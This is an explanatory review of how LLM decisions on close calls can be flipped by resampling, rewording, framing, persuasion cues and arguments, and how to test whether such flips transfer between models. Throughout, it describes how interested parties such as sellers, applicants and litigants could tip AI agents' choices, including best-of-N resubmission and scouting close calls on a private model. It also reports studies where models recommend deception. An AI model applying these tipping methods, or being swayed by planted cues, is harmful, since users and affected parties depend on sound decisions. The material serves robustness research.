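# Tipping AI close calls: whether flips transfer across models and tasks, and how cheaply they are found

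## What is a close call, and what does it mean to tip one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make decisions or help people make them. An AI agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf, may choose between two products for a shopper or tell a lawyer which side of a dispute has the better case. When one option is plainly better, a model usually picks it every time. A *close call* is a decision between two options in which a model, asked repeatedly, picks each one a substantial share of the time. In a close call, a different word order or one added sentence can settle the outcome, and the people who stand to gain from it often write part of what the model reads.

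In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models which party should win a dispute over a restriction on commercial speech. They took the dispute from a US appeals case that had split the judges, and changed the names. The outcome depends largely on whether the restriction goes further than it needs to. Given identical text, the same model sometimes found that it did not and upheld it, and sometimes found that it did and ruled for the other party. The model had weighed the arguments differently. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers to such questions found no unsound analysis in any of them.

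A *flip* is a change like this in the chosen option between an original input and a later or altered one. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme sent each of 500 such questions to each model 20 times, with every setting chosen to suppress randomness. Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. All three models date from 2024. Not all of those questions were close calls, since one differing answer in 20 was enough to count.

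### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The model's answer to a question is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible answers.

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before calculating the probabilities. If the whole answer is a single token, A or B, and the model picks A 65% of the time at temperature 1, it will pick A about 78% of the time at temperature 0.5 and nearly 100% as the temperature approaches 0. A low temperature therefore hides a close call, even though the model's original scores for A and B are just as close. The effect is less predictable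 in models that reason in writing before they answer, because an early word in the reasoning can determine the answer.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, so identical requests should get identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still vary at that setting. According to a passage from it that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the main reason is that the load on a provider's servers keeps changing, which changes how many requests they process together and therefore how the arithmetic rounds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows experimentally that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into quite different chains of reasoning.

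Many users cannot set the temperature to 0. OpenAI fixed it at 1.0 for o1, the reasoning model that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

### Choice rate, margin and push

The *choice rate* is the share of repeated answers to one input in which the model picks a given option. If the model favours the first party in 14 of 20 answers, that party's choice rate is 70%. An estimate from 20 answers is imprecise, with the usual 95% interval running from about 48% to 85%.

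The *margin* expresses the same thing as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the choice rate divided by its complement. It is zero at 50%, about 0.85 at 70% and about −4 at 1.8%. Log-odds are convenient because the effect of an input then becomes something to add. If m is the margin and d the push that an input gives toward the option, the new choice rate is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(m + d))

A push of 0.6 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, whatever the starting odds. From an even split (m = 0), it raises the choice rate from 50% to about 65%. From 1.8% (m = −4), the same push raises the rate to only about 3.2%, and reaching 50% would take a push of 4. An input that has a large effect on a close call may therefore have only an ordinary push.

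The formula comes from the random-utility models economists use to study consumer choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) applies these models to shopping agents, and its results partly support the formula. When a listing combined a claim of popularity, a shop assistant's recommendation and a claim of scarcity, GPT-4o's log-odds moved roughly as if their separate effects added up, although six product pairs are too few to rule out moderate interactions. But each extra percentage point of price cut the log-odds by about 1.1 when no sales claim was present and by only about 0.3 beside a strong popularity claim. So d is best read as a property of one input on one model in one kind of case.

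Pushes can be much larger than 0.6. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, report an extreme case in which DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning, chose one age group 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about what a good assistant would do changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named. These are pushes of roughly −3.8 and +3.1. The average shift across three benchmarks was 12 to 18 percentage points, which is a push of about 0.5 to 0.75 from an even start.

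A cue can also *backfire*, moving the choice rate away from the option it supports. In Blandfort and colleagues' moral triage task, where a model chooses which group of people to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects were backfires. Their frequency varied greatly between models, with many in GPT-5.2 without reasoning and hardly any in DeepSeek.

Flip rates need to be compared with a *noise floor*, the flip rate when the same input is repeated unchanged. For two independent answers with choice rate p, the noise floor is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50% and about 3.5% when p is 1.8%. A wording that flips half the verdicts on even calls therefore has no more effect than repeating the input. Blandfort and colleagues ran the equivalent check on choice rates by repeating every baseline, and found average drifts of 1.1 to 2.5 points, well below the shifts their cues caused.

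When a model picks an option every time, the data give only a lower bound on the margin. In the trials of Buecheler and colleagues, the model nearly always chose the product with the added sentence when prices were equal, whether that sentence was a best-seller claim or a dull statement about a serial number. To compare the strength of the two sentences, the researchers made the choice close again by raising the price of the favoured product until the model chose it only half the time. This took an increase of about 13% for the best-seller claim and 2% for the serial number.

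An average of 50% can also be mistaken for a close call. Llama-3.1-8B picked whichever product came first in about 97% of trials, so its choices averaged to an even split once the researchers balanced the order, even though the decision wasn't close in either order.

### Four ways to change the outcome

*Resampling* means giving a model the same input again and making use of the randomness in its answers. The decision shouldn't change, because the case hasn't. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's supreme court permanently removed a judge who had settled a hard custody case by tossing a coin.

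*Rewording* changes words, names or format but not the facts or the question. It too should leave the decision unchanged, but in practice it has some effect. In the only pair on which Buecheler and colleagues tried this, twelve truthful rewrites of one product description moved the extra price that GPT-4o would accept from 2.3% to 8.0%.

*Framing* changes how the same facts appear, for instance through point of view, negation, or gains against losses. GPT-4o treated a percentage and the matching fraction alike, yet it accepted a price about 22% higher for headphones when told that nine in ten buyers keep them than when told that one in ten returns them. The two statements carry the same information, so switching between them should not change a sound decision. A speaker's choice of emphasis might itself be a hint, but that would justify a small price adjustment at most, not one of about a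 fifth.

Adding a *cue* or an argument is harder to judge. A cue is a short addition that pushes toward one option, such as a stated user preference or a claim about what others think. Some cues carry real information. If experts do recommend a coffee machine, a shopping agent has reason to take that into account. GPT-4o gave such a claim weight when it was attributed to coffee experts and almost none when it was attributed to audio experts. A user's own taste should count when the agent is buying for that user, but not when it is deciding which strangers to save.

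Arguments can legitimately change a decision, and in law they must be able to. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) start from the principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides, which is pointless unless either side could persuade. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate, or the last one to speak, is no longer exercising judgment. Hard questions have no agreed right answer, so we can't check whether persuasion did good or harm. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure how much the verdict depends on the quality of the advocate when the law and the facts stay the same.

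### Who would want to tip a decision, and what they can see

An applicant for a loan, job or benefit wants a yes and writes the application. A seller wants the shopping agent to choose its product and writes the listing. A counterparty, such as the opposing side in a lawsuit or negotiation, wants the decision to go against someone else and supplies arguments for that. None of them needs to break into the system, because the model is supposed to read what they write. The platform may also have a stake, and it controls the order of the listings. Across the tests by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of trials.

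Their access differs a good deal. A litigant typically files once and sees one verdict, which doesn't show whether the choice rate was 51% or 99%. An applicant who may withdraw and resubmit sees one decision per attempt, perhaps with a fee or a delay between attempts. A seller who edits a listing and watches the sales sees something like a rough choice rate, though other factors also affect sales.

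Someone who knows which model makes the decision and can rent or download it is in the strongest position. They can recreate the decision in private and repeat it as often as their budget allows, though the operator's instructions to the model usually stay hidden and the copy is only approximate. A few models provide more information. Jev, a product of the company TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of text. Buecheler and colleagues decline to equate these stated probabilities with choice frequencies, so a single request may not reveal the margin.

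Someone who cannot query the deciding model can practise on a different one. They find or write an input on the *source* model, then try it on the *target* model. An input *transfers* if it tips one model or task and also moves another in the same direction.

### A lucky answer and a reusable input

Suppose a model is equally likely to approve or reject an application, and the applicant tries twenty rewordings once each and gets ten approvals. Those ten rewordings appear to have worked, but twenty identical requests would also have produced ten approvals on average. *Best-of-N* is the practice of making N attempts, reworded or not, and keeping one that gives the wanted result. The chance of success climbs quickly with N, so this is enough for anyone who needs only one favourable answer and can keep asking.

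A *tipping input* is a rewording, framing, cue or argument that reliably moves a close call to the wanted side. The only way to recognise one is to collect fresh answers after selecting a candidate, because the answers that led to its selection may have favoured it by chance. A tipping input may also work on another model, but an input that only seemed to work by chance has no effect to transfer.

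### Where researchers find close calls

One source of close calls is moral dilemmas without an agreed answer. The best-known collection is MoralChoice, which has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a friend has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work, and the model must choose between telling the colleague and keeping quiet. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on the collection. The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, had a language model generate 2,000 more in the same style, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases. They then asked each question in six forms (three templates, with the options in either order), ten times per form at temperature 1.

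Most models divided their answers on the ambiguous scenarios, but seven split theirs unevenly, about 80 to 20 on average. Four of those seven, including GPT-4, firmly agreed on telling the colleague. A dilemma that people find hard therefore need not be a close call for a given model. A pooled score near 50% doesn't always mean a close call either, because the score averages over the six forms and counts a form as 50% when the model gives no valid answer to it.

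De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used these scenarios in *Consistency Is Not Validity* and found that reversing the two options flipped 14.3% of a small Gemma 4 model's verdicts on the high-ambiguity ones. They sampled at temperature 0.7, so some of those flips would presumably have occurred without any reversal.

Court cases that split the judges are a second source of close calls, chosen because competent experts have already decided both ways. Pairs of equivalent products are a third. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 simulated shoppers built on six models through a mock online grocery. Other studies use pairs matched on price and rating. In *Nudging Decision Models* (2026), three models that return a choice without writing text picked the target product 47% to 49% of the time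 when nothing pushed them toward it. These rates don't show that the individual choices were close, because the experimenters balanced which product served as the target, so a model with a firm favourite in every pair would also have averaged 50%. Only repeated answers to the same pair, in the same order, can show that.

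## Are close calls easier to flip than clear cases?

Models change their answers more often on close calls than on clear cases, but some of that difference is due to chance, because answers on close calls can also change when the wording stays the same. The most detailed evidence comes from posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. In a March 2026 study, researchers gave 2,939 of these posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

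The researchers then made eleven altered versions of each post and collected one verdict per model on each version, for a total of 129,156 verdicts. On average, 12.4% of these differed from the same model's verdict on the original post.

### Which changes flip a verdict

Three of the eleven changes were surface edits that removed an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Six were persuasion cues, three pushing blame toward the narrator and three pushing it away. The other two changed the point of view.

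| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The researchers conclude that surface edits flip verdicts little more often than repeating the question does. That is true of the pooled figures and of DeepSeek, but GPT-4.1 flipped almost twice as often under surface edits as its noise floor would predict. The real gap is probably wider, because the noise floor matches the share of posts on which three identical requests did not all get the same verdict, while a flip compares only two answers. If there are two possible verdicts and p is the probability of one of them, the chance of disagreement is 3p(1 − p) for three answers and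 2p(1 − p) for two. Scaling by two thirds puts GPT-4.1's floor at about 2.6% and DeepSeek's at about 9%. Small edits therefore seem to have affected GPT-4.1 but had no visible effect on DeepSeek.

Changing the point of view had the largest effect, and 37.9% of the dilemmas kept the same verdict through every surface edit but flipped when the perspective changed. The narrator's voice may not have caused this effect. Most posts are already in the first person, and the "first-person" version mainly replaced Reddit's vocabulary with a plain question about fault, yet it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Both versions also came with their own instructions and verdict labels, so the new labels may have caused some of the flips.

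Persuasion cues raise a different problem, because some of them are evidence. A narrator's admission of having behaved this way before is a relevant fact about the conflict. A report that friends disapproved is weaker evidence, but people who know both parties may have noticed something the post leaves out. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, use relevance to distinguish information that should change a judgment from information that shouldn't. A sound adviser would stop recommending that someone keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee after learning that the person's child has a medical emergency, but wouldn't change its view because of a remark about the weather.

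By that standard, some of the 10.8% were reasonable changes of mind. The claim that other people thought the narrator was wrong caused the largest shift, raising the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Narrators' insistence that they had done nothing wrong backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. In a post about a girlfriend's caffeine habit, it changed three of the four models' verdicts to blame the narrator. Such insistence adds no facts about the conflict, although human readers might also hold it against the narrator.

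### Predicting flips from repeated answers

To measure how close a case was, the researchers sent the original posts to the models repeatedly and calculated the *normalized entropy* of the verdicts. Entropy measures how widely a set of answers is spread:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Here pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k, and K is the number of possible verdicts. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly over all of them. With five possible verdicts, an even split between two of them gives about 0.43, and one differing answer out of 14 gives about 0.16.

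They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. Suppose a model blames the other party in 14 of 15 runs, and run 1 is the exception. Nearly all the altered versions will then look like flips. If run 1 also counted toward the entropy, the same stray answer would raise both numbers, and they would correlate even if close calls were no easier to flip.

With the runs kept separate, entropy still predicted flips in all four models. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so entropy accounted for roughly 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates. GPT-4.1 seldom varied its answers, so its entropy varied too little to predict much. On a fitted curve, the chance of a flip was 15% to 25% for cases with entropy near 0.05 and 35% to 55% for cases at 0.4.

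*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found the same relationship in a very different task, answering questions about medical images. Even after training to make it steadier, one of the models tested changed its answer on 114 of 861 items when the question was reworded. The entropy of a single answer's probabilities was higher for an item that flipped than for one that did not about 82% of the time. Leaving out rewordings that altered the clinical question or reversed its polarity made almost no difference.

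Other signs of closeness are less dependable. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that answers with more hedging words were more likely to change when challenged. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), AI judges reversed themselves under challenge in 43% of the comparisons on which they had first agreed and 75% of those on which they had disagreed, though the second group had only 17 comparisons. The judges reported high confidence throughout, yet 49% of their decisions reversed. Repeating the question is therefore a better way to tell whether a call is close than asking the model how sure it is.

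### How many of those flips are chance?

An entropy of 0.4 corresponds roughly to a 9–5 split between two verdicts. Two independent answers to such a case would differ 46% of the time with no change to the text, near the middle of the fitted curve's predicted flip rate of 35% to 55%. At an entropy of 0.05, two answers to the same text would differ only about 3% of the time, far below the predicted 15% to 25%. On these figures, the alterations added more flips to the clear cases than to the close ones. The comparison is rough because it assumes that only two verdicts were possible. The curve's predictions are also hard to reconcile with the overall average flip rate of 12.4%.

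Near an even split, flip counts are a poor measure of influence in any case. If the choice rate is p on the original and p′ on the altered version, the expected flip rate is

p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′

When p is 50%, this comes to 50% whatever p′ is. An input that moved every answer to one side would therefore flip as many verdicts as an input that did nothing, and only the direction of the changes would distinguish them.

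*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) illustrates the difference between how often verdicts change and which way they change. Seven models judged the same material and then saw one another's verdicts. Of the 270 flips in which the other six had a majority, 260 went toward that majority. Most of that flipping also occurred when the models took a second look without seeing any other verdicts, so the peers' verdicts mainly affected the direction of the flips.

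Choice rates do not have this problem. Under the log-odds formula, the same push moves them much further on an even call than on a clear case. This is the best reason to expect close calls to be easier to tip, but it is derived from the formula. It cannot be confirmed case by case with the Reddit data, because the researchers collected only one verdict per model on each altered version.

Chance also complicates the study's most striking contrast. Verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "all at fault" 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for blaming the narrator and 8.9% for blaming the other party. Shared or absent blame does suggest a closer case, but random variation can also make rarer verdicts flip more often. "Other at fault" was the most common verdict, at 55.6% of the originals, and most flips ended there. If a model blames the other party 80% of the time and nobody 20% of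 the time, a repeat will differ from a first answer of "no one at fault" 80% of the time, but from "other at fault" only 20% of the time.

The exact levels are uncertain too. In discussing the caffeine post, the researchers give "no one at fault" an overall flip rate of 30.2% rather than 54.0%, and do not explain the difference. The four category rates also cannot be plain averages over the judgments behind the 12.4% overall rate. That rate would be about 18% even if every verdict other than "other at fault" had flipped at 29.8%, the lowest of the remaining rates. Still, "no one at fault" was the most fragile verdict in both accounts.

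### Cases that divide experts but not models

In legal disputes, human disagreement only loosely tracks a model's own uncertainty. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on almost nine in ten of the split appeals they tested. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were less consistent, but on a disproportionate number of questions only one or two answers differed from the rest. A model that picks one side 98% of the time still has about a one in three chance of giving at least one contrary answer in 20.

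The models also tended to be unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Whether a question is a close call in this sense therefore depends mostly on the combination of model and question. Since the collection contains no easy cases, it can't show how much more often models are unstable on hard law than on settled law.

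*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) offers similar evidence. It reanalysed figures from Choi, a legal scholar who gave GPT-4.1 thousands of rewordings of five contested legal questions, all from disputed appellate litigation. The verdict flipped in at most 1.8% of 2,000 rewordings on one question, at most 3.0% on another, and 2% to 9% on a third. Only the remaining two came near an even split, with ranges of 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%. The flip rate also depended on how it was measured. On one question, the probabilities of the answer tokens implied flips in at least 28% of rewordings, while the model's stated confidence implied at most 3.5%.

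An attacker therefore can't find a model's close calls just by looking for questions that divide people. Even if people consider a lawyer's case finely balanced, a model may rule for the other side almost every time.

### An even split does not mean an even push

A 50% choice rate doesn't show how strongly the model will respond to a cue in either direction. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, chose almost evenly between age groups, but Blandfort and colleagues' cue shifted its choices somewhat further in one direction than the reversed cue did in the other.

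Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, report what looks like a much larger asymmetry. They gave models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by crediting a teammate's work. Recommendations to deceive flipped far more often than recommendations to be honest, whether the researchers paraphrased the dilemma, sampled four more answers, or added random noise to the model's internal activations during reasoning. They infer that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of the model's internal space.

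The resampling result doesn't require that explanation. When a model answers the same input twice, switches from deceptive to honest and from honest to deceptive are on average equally common. Models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered without reasoning. If 80% of first answers are honest, deceptive answers must flip at four times the rate of honest ones, however stable either kind is. The same objection applies to the paraphrasing result, because the researchers again grouped answers by the first recommendation.

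The results of another of their tests are harder to explain by rarity. The researchers took the model's internal state at the end of two chains of reasoning that recommended the same option, moved gradually from one state to the other, and checked whether that option kept a probability above 50%. It always did for honest pairs in all four models for which they report the test. For deceptive pairs, it always did in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, but in only 83.9% of cases in Gemma 3 12B and 49.7% in Olmo 3 7B. So there is some evidence that deceptive answers are easier to dislodge, but it comes from this test on two small models, not from the flip rates.

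Tennant and colleagues found an asymmetry that resampling can't produce. They had a separate model write relevant new reasons for or against a proposed action, then rated the final advice on a scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, reasons in favour moved Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.15 on average, but it remained responsive to reasons against. In everyday dilemmas, it moved by up to 0.4 in both directions. The researchers didn't select cases where Claude was evenly split at the start, and they acknowledge that the reasons for and against may not have been equally persuasive. Still, this model seems easier to move towards caution than towards action.

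The direction of a flip can depend on the answer format as well as the case. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), AI judges pressed to reconsider tended to move toward the stricter verdict on a yes/no scale and toward the more permissive one on a graded scale. For most kinds of pressure, a single turn also flipped yes/no verdicts three to four times as often as graded ones.

Some kinds of cue flip verdicts more often than others, even when the cases are equally close. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) analysed 100,668 altered prompts on 972 items, using models that choose the better of two responses, and controlled for the margin. The odds of a flip were 18.3 times as high with a change of sentiment as with a neutral note. The ratio was 4.7 for claims about what most people think and 3.1 for appeals to authority. The odds were also about six times as high for the most easily flipped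 model as for the steadiest. Each item had a better and a worse response, so these ratios may not apply to questions with no right answer.

### The form of the answer, and reasoning

The Reddit researchers also left some posts unaltered and changed only the instructions for answering. By default, a model gave its verdict before its explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on 100 posts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where operators normally put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Both rates are nearly as high as the rate for changing the point of view, although neither change adds information about the conflict.

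When the models responded freely instead of choosing from a list, 55.0% of their verdicts changed. That figure is probably too high, because another model had to sort the free responses into categories, and its labels matched those of two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. The two raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. Still, the shift was clearly away from blame, with verdicts blaming the narrator falling from 38.2% to 9.2% as the models turned to sympathy and practical advice. Across all changes of answer format, flips that cleared the narrator outnumbered flips that blamed the narrator by more than four to one. Changes to the posts themselves flipped more verdicts toward blame (5,426) than away from it (3,283).

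Four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) flipped 19.4% of the time across the three structured formats. Reasoning made verdicts only slightly steadier in the best comparisons, which use the same underlying model with and without it. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict in all three formats for 69.2% of texts with reasoning and 67.8% without, and DeepSeek did so for 61.3% with reasoning and 58.6% without. OpenAI's o3-mini was much steadier than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but the two differ in more than reasoning.

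A model's written reasoning can also signal that its verdict is unstable. When the models checked or reconsidered their own view in all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never did so. The most likely explanation is that close cases prompt second thoughts. The researchers add that when one model checked itself on a post, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which they take as a sign that the post is the cause. But that depends on how common checking is overall, and they give two different figures for this, 45.8% and 85.6% of reasoning texts. If the higher figure is right, the models checked themselves on the same posts no more often than chance would predict.

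Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found OpenAI's o1 unstable on 14 of 50 split appeals, or 28%, a lower share than GPT-4o's even though o1 ran at a higher temperature. With only 50 questions, o1's true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 40%.

Newer reasoning models still flip. Tennant and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated conversations on 200 moral dilemmas with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with reasoning on. Swapping the order of one argument for acting and one against reversed the model's recommendation on whether to act in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting the two arguments in separate messages instead of together reversed it in 10% to 24%. Some of these flips may be noise, because they set the temperature to 0 and used one random seed per model, with no repeated baseline. But noise would not explain why all four models gave more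 weight to the second argument when the arguments came in separate messages.

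## How can transfer be told apart from a case that every model finds hard?

An attacker finds a rewording that flips one model's verdict, tries it on a second model, and sees the second model's verdict flip too. The rewording may have tipped both models, but if the case is a close call for both, asking again with the original wording would often have flipped both verdicts anyway. Counting the cases on which two models flip together can't distinguish these explanations.

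Suppose two models each judge the same 1,000 cases twice, with no tipping input added the second time, and 200 of the cases are close for both. Each model independently flips on half of the close cases and 2% of the others, which is about 116 flips, or 11.6% of all cases. If each model's flips were spread evenly over all 1,000 cases, the two would flip together on about 13. They actually flip together on about 50, nearly all of them close. The second model therefore flips on about 43% of the cases where the first does, 3.7 times its overall rate, although nothing has transferred. Among the 200 close cases, the second model flips half the time whether or not the first does.

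Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions. According to *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that such versions do not fail independently, and Eckhardt and Lee had located the cause in the inputs, some of which are hard for everyone. If b(x) and t(x) are the chances that two programs fail on input x, then, averaged over inputs,

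P(both fail) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. In the example above it is 0.037, which accounts for the 37 extra joint flips.

The same pattern appears with AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), at least two of the agents' programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, against about 115 predicted from their separate failure rates. That ratio is also 3.7, and it isn't enough to tell whether the inputs were hard for any programmer or the agents shared a weakness. The two can be difficult to separate even in principle because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, AI systems may share the prior assumptions that determine what counts as difficult.

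A simpler reason correlated errors can mislead is that the models are scored against the same outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If half the events happened, the errors of two forecasters guessing independently at random would have a correlation of about 0.8, assuming their guesses had a standard deviation of 0.25.

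### Correcting for difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much apparent agreement between models survives once difficulty is taken into account. They used the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 mostly open models to 11,994 harder ones. Earlier studies had asked whether models agreed more than their overall accuracy would predict. Jo and colleagues let the chance of a correct answer depend on the question too:

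P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Allowing d to vary removed much of the excess agreement and turned some strongly positive correlations slightly negative.

Correcting for difficulty can also hide real dependence. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed correlated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added more varied models. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the larger collection, though, the models formed two clusters that seemed to follow their origins, such as family and contributor, more closely than their accuracy or strongest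 subjects. The researchers take this as evidence of some real shared behaviour.

Studies of close calls can measure each model's margin on a question directly by asking it that question many times, so they don't have to infer difficulty from other models' mistakes. They need to do this for every target model. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) notes that one model's errors reflect both the difficulty of an item and that model's own weaknesses.

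If the same cases are close for different models, an attacker can benefit even if no input that flips one model also flips another. The attacker could use a private model to find cases on which the target's answer is likely to vary, then resubmit them to the target until it gives the desired answer. The private model would be a rough guide at best, because the models tested on split court appeals tended to be unstable on different questions.

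### What a sound test needs

Image recognition shows most clearly why a test should compare equally close cases. *Adversarial examples* are inputs with small alterations that make a model give a wrong answer. Research from 2014 and 2015 showed that an image altered to fool one classifier can also fool others. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 19,025 images that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. With one standard method, alterations made to fool a large vision transformer also fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 34.2% of images.

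The researchers then ranked the images by how close the second most likely label came to the first. Only 1.7% of the alterations transferred in the tenth of images with the clearest winner, compared with 88.2% in the tenth nearest to a tie. A stronger method transferred on 80.6% of the clearest images, so closeness is not the only factor. But two studies using the same method and models could still report very different transfer rates, depending on which images they chose.

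Real transfer can also look like failure when a case is close for the source model but clear for the target. The same push moves the choice rate much less on a clear case, so an input can push both models equally hard and seem to work only on the source. Researchers can avoid this by choosing cases with similar choice rates on both models, or by comparing changes in log-odds.

Researchers also need to run a separate control for each target by repeating the unchanged input, because noise floors can vary between models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the study of Reddit posts discussed above, they differed more than threefold.

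A second control, an irrelevant change of similar size, tests whether the content of the input matters. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a version of this control inside three open models. They used *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, to push the models toward answering trivia questions with "I don't know". Steering raised the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 2 to 5 points for confident wrong answers. A random vector that disturbed unrelated text as much as the steering vector did shifted the share for uncertain answers by only 1 to 9 points. A stronger random vector, however, also changed far more uncertain answers than confident ones. A change on close calls is therefore weak evidence that an input's content caused the change,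 unless an irrelevant input has a smaller effect.

The test should also choose the wanted option in advance and count switches both toward it and away from it. It should include cases that the target first decided for that option and cases it first decided against it, so that chance switches cancel out on average. Ozbulak and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, so their 34.2% doesn't show that the alteration pushed both classifiers toward the same mistake.

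Ruling out a lucky wording can take many fresh answers. Reliably telling a 60% choice rate from a 50% one takes roughly 400 answers with the input and 400 without, though a study can spread these over many cases. A claim about new models also requires testing on models that weren't used to choose the input, since an input chosen because it worked on five models may suit only those five. *Who Flips?* built a set of especially effective arguments by picking, for each question, the one that flipped the most models, so the arguments' success on those models probably overstates how well they would work on others. Ozbulak and colleagues had a similar problem, because they checked the other six classifiers at every step of the search.

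In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguished transfer from cases that every model finds hard. They used two models that accept both images and text to develop text inputs that defeat safety training, then tried those inputs on 14 others. The success rate of a single input ranged from 0% to 100% across those 14 models, so a test on one or two new models could have supported almost any conclusion.

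### The source-by-target matrix

A *source-by-target matrix* shows how well inputs found on each model work on every other model. Each row is a source and each column is a target. Each cell shows how far, on average, the inputs found on the source move the target's margin toward the wanted option, compared with the control. The figures below are invented and are in log-odds.

| Found on | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
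|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

If M(s, t) is the entry for source s and target t, the *signed transfer rate* is

T(s→t) = M(s, t) / M(s, s)

A value of 1 means the inputs affect the target as much as the source, 0 means they have no average effect on the target, and a negative value means they move it in the opposite direction. In the table, inputs found on A keep 75% of their effect on B and 25% on C. Inputs found on C have the opposite effect on A, at −50%. The rate is meaningful only if the inputs clearly work on the source, because dividing by a number near zero can produce almost any result.

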